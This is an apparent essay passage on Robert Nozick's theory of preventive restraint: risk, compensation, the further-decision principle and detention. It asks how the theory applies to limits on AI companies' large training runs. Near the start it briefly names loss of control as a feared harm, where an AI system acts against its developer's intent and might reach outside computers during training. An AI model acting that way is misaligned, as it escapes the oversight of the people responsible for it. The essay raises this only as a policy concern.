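# Nozick on restraining dangerous people before they do harm, and what follows for limits on AI developers

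## The question and the parts of Nozick's theory it needs

Preventive restraint is any restriction on a person meant to lessen the risk that he will violate other people's rights. The term comes from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) defended a state limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud and enforcing their contracts. His examples include curfews for certain people, gun control laws, weekly reporting to an official, and preventive detention, which means locking someone up because of a crime he may commit. Nozick concluded that justice permits little preventive restraint. Since 2023 governments have debated limits on companies that build artificial intelligence, and many of those limits would also apply before any harm occurs.

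Suppose a man has attacked nobody, but the people who assessed him judge him far more likely than most people to attack someone within the year. Suppose also that a company has filled a data centre with processors and plans to start a very large training run next week, and some experts think the resulting system could do great damage. The company hasn't hurt anyone yet either.

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Engineers start with a network of roughly random numerical parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. A program feeds the network data such as text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. In later stages the network attempts tasks, and the program adjusts the parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The finished parameters make up a model that the company can copy and use. A university can train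 a small model, but the largest runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and only a few very well-funded companies can afford one. People fear two kinds of harm from such a model. One is misuse, where a person uses the system for a wrongful end. The other is loss of control, where the system acts in ways its developer did not intend and does not stop in time. Most of that harm would come after the run, although a system that can access outside computers during training could do damage sooner.

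The questions are whether anyone may stop the man, whether anyone may stop the company, and whether the two cases are similar enough that an answer to the first question also answers the second. Nozick took up only the first, and his answer depended on whether the harm still required a wrong decision that the man had not made. He wrote nothing about AI developers, and no published work appears to apply the passage to them, so applying his argument to the company extends it. The argument makes little sense without some theory from earlier in his book.

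### Rights and boundary crossings

Nozick treats rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what people may do to one another, rather than as goals. Suppose that a mob, enraged by a crime, is about to burn down part of a town, and that an official could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If the official's goal were to minimize rights violations, he should punish the man. Nozick holds that he may not, because each person has only one life, and what others gain from his sacrifice does not compensate him for his loss. So nobody can justify restraining a dangerous person simply by showing that the restraint would prevent more rights violations than it involves.

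These limits leave room for self-defence. In principle, Nozick allows force even against an innocent threat, such as a man thrown down a well onto someone at the bottom. It is less clear whether rights also give way to prevent a catastrophe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, averting "catastrophic moral horror" is the one condition that could permit violating them. Nozick commits to less than that. In a footnote, he raises the question and says he hopes largely to avoid it. The book therefore has no worked-out rule to support a case about AI that rests on the size of the possible disaster.

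Nozick pictures a person's rights as a line around an area that belongs to that person. A boundary crossing is an act that enters the area without the person's consent. One simple rule would forbid every crossing, so that the crosser faces punishment on top of any compensation he owes. Another would permit every crossing as long as the crosser pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened.

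Nozick rejects the permissive rule for several reasons. It lets the crosser keep the whole benefit of a deal the two parties might have struck on other terms. It fails for injuries, such as death, that no payment can compensate. It also causes fear. A person who hears that a neighbour broke his arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if he hears that someone may break his own arm next month and pay him $2,000 for it, he will spend the month afraid. The many people who are never injured receive nothing for their fear, so the public has an interest in forbidding the act outright.

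But the strict rule would punish accidents and block useful acts whose victims nobody can identify or reach beforehand to ask for consent. Nozick takes a middle position. People may forbid the crossings that others fear, and they should permit some of the rest if the victims are compensated, though he admits that he has no exact principle for deciding which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* calls this a surprising weakening of rights, from a power to refuse an interference to a claim to payment for it, and finds it hard to reconcile with his description elsewhere of people as inviolable. The tension matters for preventive restraint because a dangerous person has rights too, and much depends on whether others may override them if they pay compensation.

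### Risk

Acts that only might cross a boundary, rather than certainly crossing one, are harder for a theory of rights to place, and Nozick gives the problem several pages of his fourth chapter. If the theory forbids every act with some chance of violating someone's rights, it forbids driving, flying and lighting a stove. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, which carries a minute risk that another person will die in a fire, though that person plainly has no right that the toast not be made. If the theory instead forbids only acts that are certain to cross a boundary, a man may point a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pull the trigger, and the stranger has no complaint unless it fires.

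An obvious remedy is a threshold. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *H* a measure of how bad it is, and *v* some fixed value, the same for all acts. An act violates a person's rights if

*p* × *H* ≥ *v*.

This has the attractive result that the worse the harm, the smaller the chance of it that anyone must put up with. But it is hard to choose *v*. Nozick works in the natural-rights tradition of the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, which holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. A stolen penny is a certain harm, so *p* is 1 and *v* can be no greater than the harm of losing a penny. If, for illustration, death is a billion times as bad as losing a penny, then any act with at least a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a given person violates that person's rights, and many ordinary activities are again forbidden. If *v* is raised enough to permit them, petty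 theft no longer counts as a violation. A theorist could use one rule for certain harms and another for risks, but would still have to explain why the line falls at one probability and not at a slightly higher one. Nozick could not see a principled way for the tradition to do that.

Nozick wonders in a footnote whether it is a mistake to look for a cut-off at all. Probability varies continuously, so any point on the scale will look arbitrary. A better theory might sort risky acts by some other feature, but he had no such theory to offer. Smith has since proposed one of this kind, which separates the probability of a harm from its normalcy, roughly how far events would have to stray from their normal course for the harm to occur. McKerlie (2020), in *Rights and Risk*, also thinks that Nozick's argument can be answered. Sobel, in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, is more pessimistic,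 at least about libertarians who hold that each person owns himself. He points out that strong rights against every infringement would rule out very mildly toxic pollution and planes overhead, and he finds serious flaws in even the most sophisticated attempts to repair the view from within.

Small risks also add up. A hundred people may each do something too safe to worry anyone, yet their combined acts may endanger everyone. Stopping one person would hardly help, and stopping all of them would be needlessly strict. A government can choose which activities to allow. It may permit mining and railways but forbid a game that is no more dangerous to bystanders and has little value. In the state of nature, Locke and Nozick's term for life without a government, nobody has the standing to make that choice. Anyone deciding which of several AI companies must stop would face the same difficulty if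 each company added only a little to a shared danger.

Nozick lists three possible policies for a single risky act: forbid it, permit it if the agent compensates the people whose boundaries he actually crosses, or permit it only if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, including those who come to no harm. He considers the third the fairest in principle but enormously cumbersome in practice, since someone would have to calculate and collect a payment for each small risk. Compensating only the actual victims is much more manageable, but it assumes that the agent will have the money when harm occurs.

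### The principle of compensation

Some people could not pay for the harm they might do and have no insurance to cover it. Others are more dangerous than most when they do something ordinary. Nozick's example is an epileptic who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but nobody can tell in advance whether he will hurt someone. "Why should he bear the full burden of our inability?" Nozick asks. He answers that others may forbid the man to drive but must then compensate him for the disadvantage the ban causes him in a society that depends on cars.

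On Nozick's view, the people who gain safety from the ban owe the banned driver only the amount by which his taxis cost more than a car would have. If taxis cost $5,000 a year and running a car would have cost $3,500, they owe him $1,500 a year.

Nozick contrasts the epileptic with someone who plays Russian roulette on other people without their consent. Those people may stop him in self-defence, and they owe him nothing for the lost amusement. Similarly, if a factory's neighbours prevent the manufacturer from using a cheap but very risky process, they need not compensate him for the money he loses, even if the process would have done no damage.

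Nozick first suggests that these people differ because driving is a normal and important part of almost everyone's life, whereas roulette and hazardous manufacturing are not. He recognizes that this depends on how one describes the act, since roulette is also a way of having fun and the risky process is also a way of earning a living. So he turns from the kind of act to the position in which the ban leaves the person. The final version of his principle of compensation applies to those who, for their own security, forbid acts that only might harm others. They must compensate anyone whom the ban disadvantages compared with the normal situation. Being worse off than before the ban is not enough to justify a claim. The manufacturer loses his most profitable option but has other ways to make money, so he has no claim. He would have one if the dangerous process were the only way he could earn a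 living.

Nozick argues that people may have a right to forbid a dangerous act only on condition that they compensate the person they restrain. He is answering the objection that they either have a right to forbid the act, and owe nothing, or have no such right, and should leave it alone. In his view, they need not bargain for the person's consent at whatever price he asks, because his refraining leaves them no better off than if he had never existed. Nozick compares such a bargain to paying a blackmailer for silence, and he sees no reason to let the dangerous party profit from it.

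He concedes that the principle is still "somewhat fuzzy", and he has no theory of what counts as a disadvantage. It still has a fairly definite implication for the company, which resembles the manufacturer more than anyone else in the chapter. If the resemblance holds, a company that can still sell other products could not claim its lost profits from a public that forbade the run. But the principle only determines who pays, and Nozick offers no way to measure whether the risk of a training run is serious enough for anyone to forbid it.

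### The ban on risky private justice

Nozick describes how a state could arise without violating rights. People in the state of nature hire agencies to protect them until one agency dominates its area. That agency forbids outsiders to punish its clients by unreliable methods, such as reading tea leaves, because the outsiders may punish innocent people. The ban leaves the outsiders unable to defend themselves, so under the principle of compensation the agency must protect those it disadvantages. An agency that controls the use of force in this way and protects everyone in its area is a minimal state.

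The agency may impose the ban before anyone has been wrongfully punished. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the riskiness of an outsider's procedure is enough to justify the ban, and the clients need not show that he has violated their rights. But the agency must distinguish among outsiders by how risky their methods are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may suppress the reckless without compensating them, and it must leave alone those whose methods are about as safe as its own. It must compensate those in between, whose methods are risky enough to forbid but not so risky that they forfeit any claim to compensation.

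Critics doubt that the story works, and Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that it fails at every step. Someone persuaded by Warren might reject both the ban on private justice and preventive restraint. Nozick's later argument addresses people who accept the ban but condemn preventive restraint. He points out that every legal system that forbids private punishment already forbids conduct that might have turned out harmless. Anyone who thinks such a system can be just therefore needs some other reason to object when the authorities restrain a man who has not yet attacked anyone.

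## Nozick's test of 1974: does the harm still depend on a decision not yet made?

Nozick needed such a reason himself, for a case about rival protection agencies. If the dominant agency may forbid outsiders to punish people by risky methods, perhaps it may also forbid anyone to join a rival agency, since a strong rival is dangerous too. This argument would justify far more force than he wanted. He answers this objection in *Further Considerations on the Argument for the State*, the sixth chapter of his book, with a distinction that he later applies to dangerous individuals.

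Nozick first shows why stopping a rival early is tempting. He imagines two people without a government, each of whom can join an agency and can also try to keep the other from joining one. In his illustrative values, each gets 5 if both join and neither interferes. If only one tries to stop the other, he gets 6 and the other gets 4. If both try, each gets 5. Trying is never worse than leaving the other alone and is sometimes better, so two rational people without moral scruples would both try. Even a decent person has some excuse, because he can be surer of his own peaceful intentions than of anyone else's. Nozick finds that moral arguments about the situation as a whole become "very messy", so he asks instead whether something about the act of stopping the other person makes it wrong.

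### Two countries and equal odds

People already draw a line in the case of war. Under the usual doctrine, country X may attack country Y first if Y is about to attack, or if Y has announced that it will attack once its forces are ready and expects that to be soon. X may not attack merely because Y is getting stronger and, given how nations behave, might well attack when it is stronger still. Probability seems to explain the difference, since a country about to attack will almost certainly do so, while one that is only building up its army may never attack.

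Nozick tests this explanation by comparing threats that are equally probable. Suppose experts from neutral countries think there is a one-in-twenty chance that Y, the growing country, will attack X within ten years. Now suppose instead that Y's laboratories have just produced a "super-device" that has a one-in-twenty chance of conquering X and will otherwise do nothing. Perhaps nobody knows whether it works, or perhaps it is random by design. Y is committed to using it within a week, and the countdown has begun. Nozick thinks that X may attack in self-defence, or may first demand that Y dismantle the device within two days. He thinks X could also act if Y were spinning a roulette wheel with a one-in-forty chance of inflicting the damage of war on X, but may not attack a country that is only arming, even if the chance of war is also one in forty.

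The threshold rule for risks, *p* × *H* ≥ *v*, cannot produce this pair of verdicts whatever the value of *v*, because the probability and the harm are the same in both cases. Probability still matters, since Nozick lets X act against the device only if the chance of harm is high enough. But he denies that a high enough chance is sufficient when the harm still depends on a decision not yet made.

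The two cases also differ in how much time X has. The device leaves X a week, while the arms build-up may leave it ten years to find allies, negotiate or strengthen its own army, and force is hard to justify while such options remain. To isolate the feature Nozick cares about, we have to give X only a week in the second case too. Suppose Y's government will meet next week to consider for the first time whether to attack, the experts again put the chance at one in twenty, and X will have no defence after the meeting. It is still plausible that X must wait, but much less obvious than when X had ten years.

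### Three versions of the principle

Nozick distinguishes the cases by whether the harm depends on a further decision by Y. Once Y has started the device, Y need do nothing more, and if the device conquers X, then Y has conquered X. If Y is only arming, conquering X would require a further decision. A large army puts Y in a better position to attack, which makes that decision more likely, but Y has not yet made it. Nozick did not name his rule, but "further-decision principle" describes it well enough.

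Nozick's first, tentative statement of the test is that an act is not wrong, and nobody may prohibit it, if it is harmless without a further major decision to do wrong. To check this, he imagines that the agent is unalterably fixed against making the later wrong decision and asks whether the act would still be wrong. A country that could never bring itself to attack, for example, does nothing wrong by raising an army. The exception is an act that the agent plans as a prelude to the wrong. Others may prohibit that act even if it would be harmless on its own, because the agent has already decided what it is for.

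Nozick then sets out stricter and looser versions of the test. An ordinary crime can illustrate them. A man buys a can of petrol for his lawnmower. Two days later he quarrels with his neighbour and decides to burn down her shed, which stands against their shared fence. He soaks some rags in the petrol and piles them on his own side. That night he puts a lighted candle in the pile. The flame will take ten minutes to reach the rags, and until then he can blow it out.

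On the strictest version, others may prohibit him only from passing the last clear point at which he could reverse his last wrong decision, so they may not prohibit anything he does until the ten minutes are nearly up. A less strict version lets them prohibit the last wrong decision needed for the harm, with an adjustment for cases where any one of several acts would complete it. They may then forbid him to light the candle, but not to pile up the rags.

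The loosest version covers every wrong decision, every action based on one, and any dangerous action that needs no further wrong decision. It covers placing the rags, because the neighbour put them there to burn the shed. It would also cover a man who meant no harm but carelessly lit a bonfire beside the fence in a high wind. No version covers buying petrol for the mower, even if the neighbour knows that he has a violent temper and that a full can in the garage makes arson more likely. If he had bought the petrol for the fire, the purchase would have been a planned prelude.

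Nozick doesn't choose among the three versions, because even the loosest forbids stopping people from joining or strengthening a rival agency, which is all he needs. Anyone who wants to use the principle elsewhere has to choose, and there is little reason to choose the stricter versions. Criminal courts face a similar choice when they decide how far a person must go before he is guilty of an attempt. *Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, a section of a criminal law treatise, discusses the rule that an attempt begins only with the last act, such as pulling the trigger. No jurisdiction requires the last act in every case, and the treatise notes that the police could hardly prevent any crime under such a rule. The casebook chapter *Inchoate Offenses*, on crimes that stop short of the intended harm, also warns against rules so rigid that the police must wait and risk the crime being committed. It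 recognizes the opposite danger too, that an unfriendly observer will mistake ambiguous behaviour for preparation. That danger is a reason to demand good evidence of the man's decision, but it doesn't show that he is entitled to finish laying his fire.

In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan doubts that an innocent person should have to bear an increased risk of murder so that the would-be murderer has a chance to change his mind. This is an objection to defending a strict line out of respect for the wrongdoer. McMahan thinks the would-be murderer should bear the burden, because by forming the intention he created a situation in which one of them must.

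McMahan says the same about a man who is still deciding whether to commit murder. Suppose the victim's risk of being murdered was close to zero until this man began to consider it, and rises to 10 percent while he deliberates. If nobody will be able to stop him later, McMahan sees no reason why the victim should bear that risk. This goes beyond Nozick's loosest version, since the man has not decided anything. But McMahan holds that even deliberating about a murder is blameworthy, so his argument does not extend to a country that is arming without considering an attack.

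### When an old decision only needs confirming

Y could presumably still cancel the countdown, since X's ultimatum would otherwise be pointless. So even in the case where Nozick permits force, the harm depends in one sense on what Y chooses over the next few days. If those choices counted as further decisions, X would not be permitted to use force until Y could no longer stop the device.

In a footnote, Nozick says that others may prohibit someone from starting a process whose possible harm does not depend on significant new decisions, though it "may require reaffirmation of old ones". The man with the candle has to keep choosing not to blow it out, but he is only sticking to his plan. He had no such plan when he bought petrol for the mower, so any harm still depended on a significant new decision.

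The line is harder to find in other cases. Suppose Y's leaders vowed to attack as soon as they had fifty divisions. A new government then takes office and neither repeats the vow nor withdraws it. When the fiftieth division is ready, an order to attack might confirm the old decision or be a new one. The difference matters because only a decision already made gives X a right to act. Nozick says that the decisions that count are "major" or "significant", but he defines neither word. His example also conflicts with the strictest version of the principle, which, taken literally, would make X wait until Y could no longer stop the countdown. Nozick lets X attack days earlier.

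In the same footnote, Nozick admits that the distinction between prohibiting an act and preventing it "wobbles" in these cases. Prohibiting an act means forbidding it and punishing those who do it, while preventing it means stopping it in advance. Nozick states his principle as a limit on prohibition, but the pre-emptive attack he begins with is prevention. If the neighbour kicks the rags apart while the candle is burning and knocks the man down, an observer may be unable to tell whether she is punishing him for starting the fire or stopping it from spreading. So the principle must cover prevention as well as punishment. Otherwise it would not settle whether X may bomb the device, which is the question Nozick set out to answer.

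### Decisions that other people make

Nozick's first statement of the principle does not specify who must make the further wrong decision. It would therefore protect someone who publishes the plans of bank alarm systems, since the plans are harmless unless another person decides to rob a bank. Nozick notices this, and thinks the clearest candidates for prohibition are acts that nobody could have reason to do except to help wrongdoers, but he adds that one can always imagine an eccentric with legitimate reasons. He sets the question aside. People who join a protection agency can have respectable reasons, such as self-defence, and any later wrong would be their own, so his final wording concerns wrong decisions that the agent himself has not yet made.

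Some hold that if one man talks another into a crime, only the second is responsible, because he could have refused. Nozick suspects that they picture each crime as carrying a fixed amount of responsibility, measurable by its punishment, so that once the man who committed it has been fully punished, no punishment remains for the man who persuaded him. Nozick replies that "Responsibility is not a bucket" that empties as people take their shares. If a lone murderer would get *n* years, courts may give two people who commit a murder together *n* years each, rather than *n*/2.

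So the further-decision principle does not excuse the persuader. He has already done his part in bringing about the wrong, and what happens next is not up to him. Nozick suggests that persuading someone to do wrong may be wrong in itself, in which case the principle never protected it. In an endnote, he tentatively applies this idea to universities, suggesting that a university might be entitled to discipline a lecturer who deliberately gets its students to do something for which it could discipline both students and staff. He adds that he is not arguing for narrower constitutional limits on free speech.

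This removes a bad argument for excusing the persuader, but it does not settle what to do about the publisher. The persuader and the lecturer intend the wrong, whereas the publisher may want to embarrass the banks into buying better alarms and may only foresee that burglars will read the plans too. Nozick does not say how likely a burglary must be, or how hard the plans must be to find elsewhere, before others may stop publication. Anyone who makes something that other people can misuse, including an AI developer, is more like the publisher than the persuader.

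### Waiting until it is too late

A country that succeeds in arming itself may leave others unable to resist it. The neighbour who lets the man keep his petrol can still call the fire brigade if he starts a fire. But if X lets Y build an overwhelming army and Y then decides to attack, X will have the right to defend itself but won't be able to. Nozick raises this objection to his own view and asks how anyone can expect X to hold back.

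Nozick replies that if the early stages of Y's build-up involve no commitment to a later wrong, and Y has good, non-aggressive reasons for them, it is "not absurd" to hold that others may not interfere, even though they will be in a weaker position later. This is a modest claim, given that X's survival could depend on this point.

Nozick accepts that X loses something. Locke had written that people who unite for greater security do not injure the freedom of those outside. Nozick answers in an endnote that this may be true of the outsiders' freedom but not of their security, because they become more likely to suffer injustices they cannot resist. Locke himself recognized elsewhere that a person is worse off exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than to that of 100,000 single men. But Nozick uses "harm" only for boundary crossings, and a loss of security is not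 one. The objection therefore describes a real loss that his theory does not count as a wrong.

X also cannot gain the right to interfere by offering compensation. Nozick imagines a nation that forbids its neighbour to arm, annexes it, and claims that the protection it now provides compensates the neighbour's citizens for the ban. He leaves it "as an exercise for the reader" to explain why this would still be aggression. A likely answer is that the principle of compensation applies only to bans that people may impose if they compensate those they restrict. If nobody may forbid a country to arm for peaceful reasons, compensation cannot make such a ban permissible.

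The better defence of Nozick's reply is that both sides can use the objection. If X may attack because Y's growth will leave X helpless, then Y has reason to fear an attack from X, and by the same reasoning Y may strike first. As McMahan describes, once states accept that they may fight to prevent future aggression, hostile states have more reason to strike first, and everyone becomes less secure. This shows that a general permission would be dangerous, but not that a country with good evidence and no other defence would wrong its rival by attacking.

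McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) does not discuss Nozick, but it contains cases that are harder for the reply. In one of them, an illness is about to leave you temporarily paralysed, and only one hospital can keep you alive. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless. You overhear him telling an accomplice his plan and find the details in his diary, but he persuades the police that you are delusional. McMahan thinks that you may kill him now if you have no other way to survive. As in Nozick's objection, you would be unable to resist if you waited. The loosest version of the further-decision principle also permits you to act, because your enemy has already made the wrong decision and begun to prepare. McMahan reaches the same verdict if the enemy has only formed the intention and announced it. The loosest version can allow this too,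 since it covers wrong decisions as well as actions based on them.

In McMahan's other case, the harm does not depend on a future decision. Doctors find that a five-year-old boy has a rare combination of genes that gives him a greater than 99 percent chance of becoming a serial killer, even with the best treatment. McMahan allows that it might be permissible to isolate him for life if nothing less would protect other people. Those who isolated him would still wrong him, because he has done nothing to lose his rights, and they would owe him compensation, including considerable efforts to make his life normal and happy.

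On this view, necessity can sometimes override the rights of someone who has made no wrong decision. Nozick does not consider that possibility in his reply. He concludes that others may not interfere, which leaves no room for interference that is permissible but unjust. Necessity would seldom permit X to go to war, because a war is certain to kill people and the attack it is meant to prevent is uncertain. McMahan thinks that only "near-apocalyptic" harms, discounted for their uncertainty, would outweigh those deaths. So Nozick's reply holds up fairly well for ordinary dangers, but it does not resolve extreme cases, where he had already left open whether rights give way.

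In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that was about to start operating. Bombing it once it was running would have released a catastrophic amount of radioactive material, so in McMahan's view Israel reasonably thought it was losing its only realistic chance to act. Iraq had a respectable explanation, that it wanted electricity, but McMahan finds this implausible for a country with so much oil. He also cites an official Baghdad newspaper that had described the reactor as intended for use against "the Zionist enemy". He thinks the case that Israel's attack was legitimate is very strong, although he grants that Israel had no reason to expect a particular Iraqi attack at a specific time.

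Under Nozick's principle, the answer would depend on whether Iraq's leaders had decided to use a bomb against Israel or only wanted to be able to build one. Israel could not be sure which, and it could not wait to find out. A supporter of Nozick could accept that a threatened country needs less proof when its opportunity to act is closing, but still require some evidence of a wrong decision. The loss of power would then count toward justifying an attack, but it would not justify attacking every country that grows strong.

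### The theory Nozick does not supply

Nozick says that he need not provide the theory that would explain why his distinction matters, and that looking for one would lead quickly to "fundamental questions". He may be right that he doesn't need one for his immediate purpose, which was to show that a right to forbid unreliable punishment does not imply a right to forbid people to join rival agencies. For that, it is enough that the two bans differ in a way that seems morally significant. But apart from the examples, the chapter contains little to change the mind of a reader who thinks that X may attack the country that is arming.

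Respect for free choice might provide the missing theory, since using force against a person before he has decided to do wrong denies him the chance to decide well. But McMahan points out that an attacker can also repent halfway through an attack, and nobody thinks the victim must allow for that. A change of heart is less likely at that stage, but that is again a difference in probability, which Nozick had ruled out as the explanation.

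McMahan's own theory is that people lose their protection against defensive force when they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. This explains why X may stop the super-device and why a settled intention can be enough, and it fits the idea that ordinary rearmament gives X no such right. But McMahan also argues that soldiers who are still in their barracks, and know nothing of their leaders' plans for an unjust war, can be liable to attack. They chose to join an army, they could foresee that it might order them to fight unjustly, and they will probably obey. Enlisting is not usually wrong in itself, and these soldiers have not yet decided to fight in any unjust war. If McMahan is right about them, people can sometimes lose their protection through an innocent act that makes their own later wrongdoing more likely, which Nozick's principle rules out.

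## What Nozick concluded in 1974 about restraining dangerous people

In the last few pages of the same chapter, Nozick turns from countries to individuals. He ends up close to opposing locking people up on a prediction, but he is less sure than some readers have suggested, and he makes an exception for some people. After an attack in Berlin in December 2016, politicians debated whether the state could put potential terrorists into preventive custody. The security researcher Matthias Leese presented Nozick's book as a powerful argument against it, drawing on the inviolability of individual rights and the unpredictability of human decisions. Unpredictability is not Nozick's reason, however.

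### What counts as preventive restraint

Nozick starts with preventive detention, which is detaining someone because he is predicted to be significantly more likely than normal to commit a crime. The prediction may rest partly on his earlier crimes, but the detention is not a punishment for them.

He then extends the idea to preventive restraint, which ranges from weekly reports and curfews to gun control laws. Such restraint can apply to people the authorities haven't identified as dangerous. A handgun ban, for example, restrains careful owners as well as violent ones.

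Nozick's definition of preventive restraint covers only restrictions meant to prevent future wrongs by the people restricted. In a parenthesis, he excludes laws against publishing the plans of bank alarm systems, which restrain a publisher because of what burglars may do. His conclusions about preventive restraint therefore don't settle whether such laws are just. The definition seems to cover some gun control but not all of it, although Nozick does not say so. A ban on owning guns restrains people who might shoot someone, while a ban on selling them restrains dealers because of what buyers might do. A limit on an AI developer would also fall outside the definition if its only purpose were to stop customers from misusing the product.

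### Why acting early is not the objection

Nozick thinks that preventive restraint cannot be unjust merely because it comes before any harm, since the ban on private punishment also restrains people before they do harm. In an endnote, he admits that this argument assumes private punishment is forbidden because it is dangerous, and that there might be other reasons, as the Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz had reminded him. For example, someone might hold that punishment expresses the judgment of a whole community, so no private person could deliver it even if his methods never failed. If a reason of that kind is enough to justify the ban on its own, a person can consistently support the ban and oppose every restraint imposed before a wrong.

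Nozick refers readers to a long work on prevention in the law that Dershowitz was writing. In *Preventive Confinement*, Dershowitz (1973) describes a continuum. At one end, officials search for criminal tendencies and confine people as early in life as possible. At the other end is an ordinary prison sentence, which punishes a past crime but also stops the prisoner from committing new ones while he is inside. Because ordinary sentences are partly preventive, it is harder to condemn prevention as foreign to the law. But unlike a convicted burglar, a man detained purely on a prediction has done nothing to earn his confinement.

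Nozick then says he does not know whether preventive restraint can be distinguished, on grounds of justice, from the similar prohibitions on which legal systems depend. He says that "perhaps" the further-decision principle helps. If the tea-leaf reader punishes an innocent person his method picks out, the harm follows without any further wrong decision, whereas a man who is merely likely to attack someone still has to decide to do it.

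### Mechanisms and people who have yet to decide

Nozick gives different answers for two kinds of people. Some people may be incapable of making a future decision, so that others view them "merely as mechanisms now set into operation" that will or may do wrong. A man who attacks people while sleepwalking might be an example. Nozick says that restraining such people "possibly will seem legitimate" if the public compensates them for the disadvantages. He adds that other considerations may still rule it out, but doesn't say what they are.

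Nozick is firmer about people whose feared wrongs really depend on decisions they have not yet made. The further-decision principle rules out restraining them preventively, whether by detention, a curfew or a weekly report to an official, however small the burden. It also rules out gun control if there is no better justification for it than the owners' possible future crimes.

In a footnote, Nozick asks whether this still holds if the restrainers pay full compensation, enough to leave the person as well off as he would have been without the restraint, but he doesn't answer. His earlier arguments suggest that it should. He had denied that a nation may forbid its neighbour to arm, even if it pays compensation. His argument about general fear also supports this, since many people would fear a government that could detain anyone as long as it paid him. But Nozick permits some boundary crossings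 with compensation and never says exactly which, so his theory leaves the question open.

### Resort detention centres

Nozick has a second argument, for readers who are not persuaded that the further-decision principle makes a difference here. Even if preventive restraint is no worse in principle than the ban on private punishment, and the danger is serious enough to justify it, the restrained person might never have harmed anyone. The principle of compensation therefore entitles him to compensation, as it does an epileptic who is forbidden to drive.

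Compensating people for minor requirements might be easy, and Nozick thinks the public should perhaps pay something even when a requirement causes no real disadvantage. Curfews would require substantial compensation. He thinks detention takes away so much that compensating people for it is almost impossible. Perhaps the public could do so only by setting aside a pleasant area for people predicted to be highly dangerous, which would be fenced and guarded but have resort hotels and recreational facilities.

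Nozick would allow the centre to charge residents for some of its costs, but no more than their normal rent and food bills, and only if they could still earn about what they earned outside. If a man used to spend $1,700 a month on rent and food, the centre could charge him up to that amount. But if he lost his job by moving there and could find nothing comparable inside, the same charge would use up his savings, and Nozick would not permit it.

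As a test, Nozick suggests that if many people try to get sent to the centre, it is more than luxurious enough to compensate someone for being kept out of ordinary society. He concedes that a less attractive place might be enough in theory, since the public owes compensation only for disadvantages. But he thinks detention probably calls for full compensation, because it hampers a person in so many activities and the damage is hard to estimate in any other way.

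The test doesn't show that everyone inside is adequately compensated. The people most eager to enter will be those with the least to lose, such as a lonely man without work. Their eagerness is weak evidence of what the centre is worth to a woman who has to leave her children. Nozick notes that removal from society hurts some people more than others, but he still suggests that a place that lures some may compensate all its residents. An attractive centre would also give people a reason to appear dangerous so that they could get in. Nozick himself adds that residents would have to live among other dangerous people, and that more luxury might not make up for that.

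Nozick mentions such places to show supporters of preventive detention what they must be willing to pay for, not to propose building them, and he expects the cost to seriously limit the public's use of it. He immediately condemns any scheme without adequate compensation. He says this requirement and the further-decision principle together leave "little, if any, scope for legitimate preventive restraint".

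The further-decision principle is more restrictive than the duty to compensate. It rules out restraining people who have yet to decide whether to do harm, however much the public pays. The duty only makes restraint expensive, and a rich country could afford to keep a few dozen very dangerous people in comfort. Someone who accepts only the duty therefore has a reason to restrain fewer people and treat them much better, but not to stop restraining people altogether.

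Douglas reports in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* that some philosophers would also compensate people quarantined for an infectious disease, and he suggests that people in preventive detention might be due the same. But he is discussing offenders who have already served all the punishment they deserve, and he acknowledges that they may have lost some protection through their crimes that the sick retain. Nozick's argument also covers people with no criminal record, who have a stronger claim to compensation.

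Public policy did not follow Nozick's conclusion. Dershowitz returned to the subject in his book *Preemption* (2006). An excerpt on the website of VPM, a public broadcaster, describes democracies as moving from deterring and reacting to harm towards preventing it.

### Why the public need not hire people to accept restraint

The public could offer a man money to agree to stay indoors at night instead of forcing him to. Nozick asks why this isn't required. The amounts of money involved can be quite different.

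Suppose a curfew costs a man a night job that pays $100 a week more than the daytime work he could easily find. It also keeps him from going out in the evening, as nearly everyone else can, and $150 a week would make up for that. Full compensation would be $250 a week, but on Nozick's principle his neighbours owe him only $150. He has no claim to the lost wages, for the same reason that the manufacturer has no claim to his most profitable process. If the neighbours instead had to buy his agreement to the curfew, and were frightened enough to pay up to $2,000 a week between them, he could refuse every offer below that amount.

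Nozick gives two reasons for not making the neighbours bargain with the man. The first is that the bargain would resemble blackmail, which he discussed earlier, because the neighbours would be buying only the safety they would have if the man did not exist. The man is not quite a blackmailer, since he goes out at night for his own reasons. He should therefore get something for the disadvantages of staying at home, but he need not get whatever price he can extract. The second reason is that the man would have a monopoly, because only he can agree to stay at home. Nozick sees no reason why monopoly prices should decide how the benefits are shared.

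The monopoly disappears in one kind of case. Suppose twenty people each add about equally to a danger, and the town would be safe enough if any five of them accepted restraint. The town doesn't need any particular person's agreement, so the twenty have some reason to undercut one another. Nozick notes that hiring some of them might then achieve the public's goal without restraining everyone. He had said earlier that when risks add up, nobody in a state of nature has the right to pick who must stop. Hiring would help with that problem too, because the people who mind restraint least would volunteer. His first reason for not requiring a bargain still applies, but his second is much weaker.

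### Why compensation is only partial

It may still seem odd to pay the man $150 rather than nothing or $250. If the neighbours have a right to restrain him because he is dangerous, they should owe him nothing. If they have no such right, because he might live unrestrained without hurting anyone, they should owe him at least full compensation. Paying only for disadvantages looks like a compromise by someone who can't tell which position is correct.

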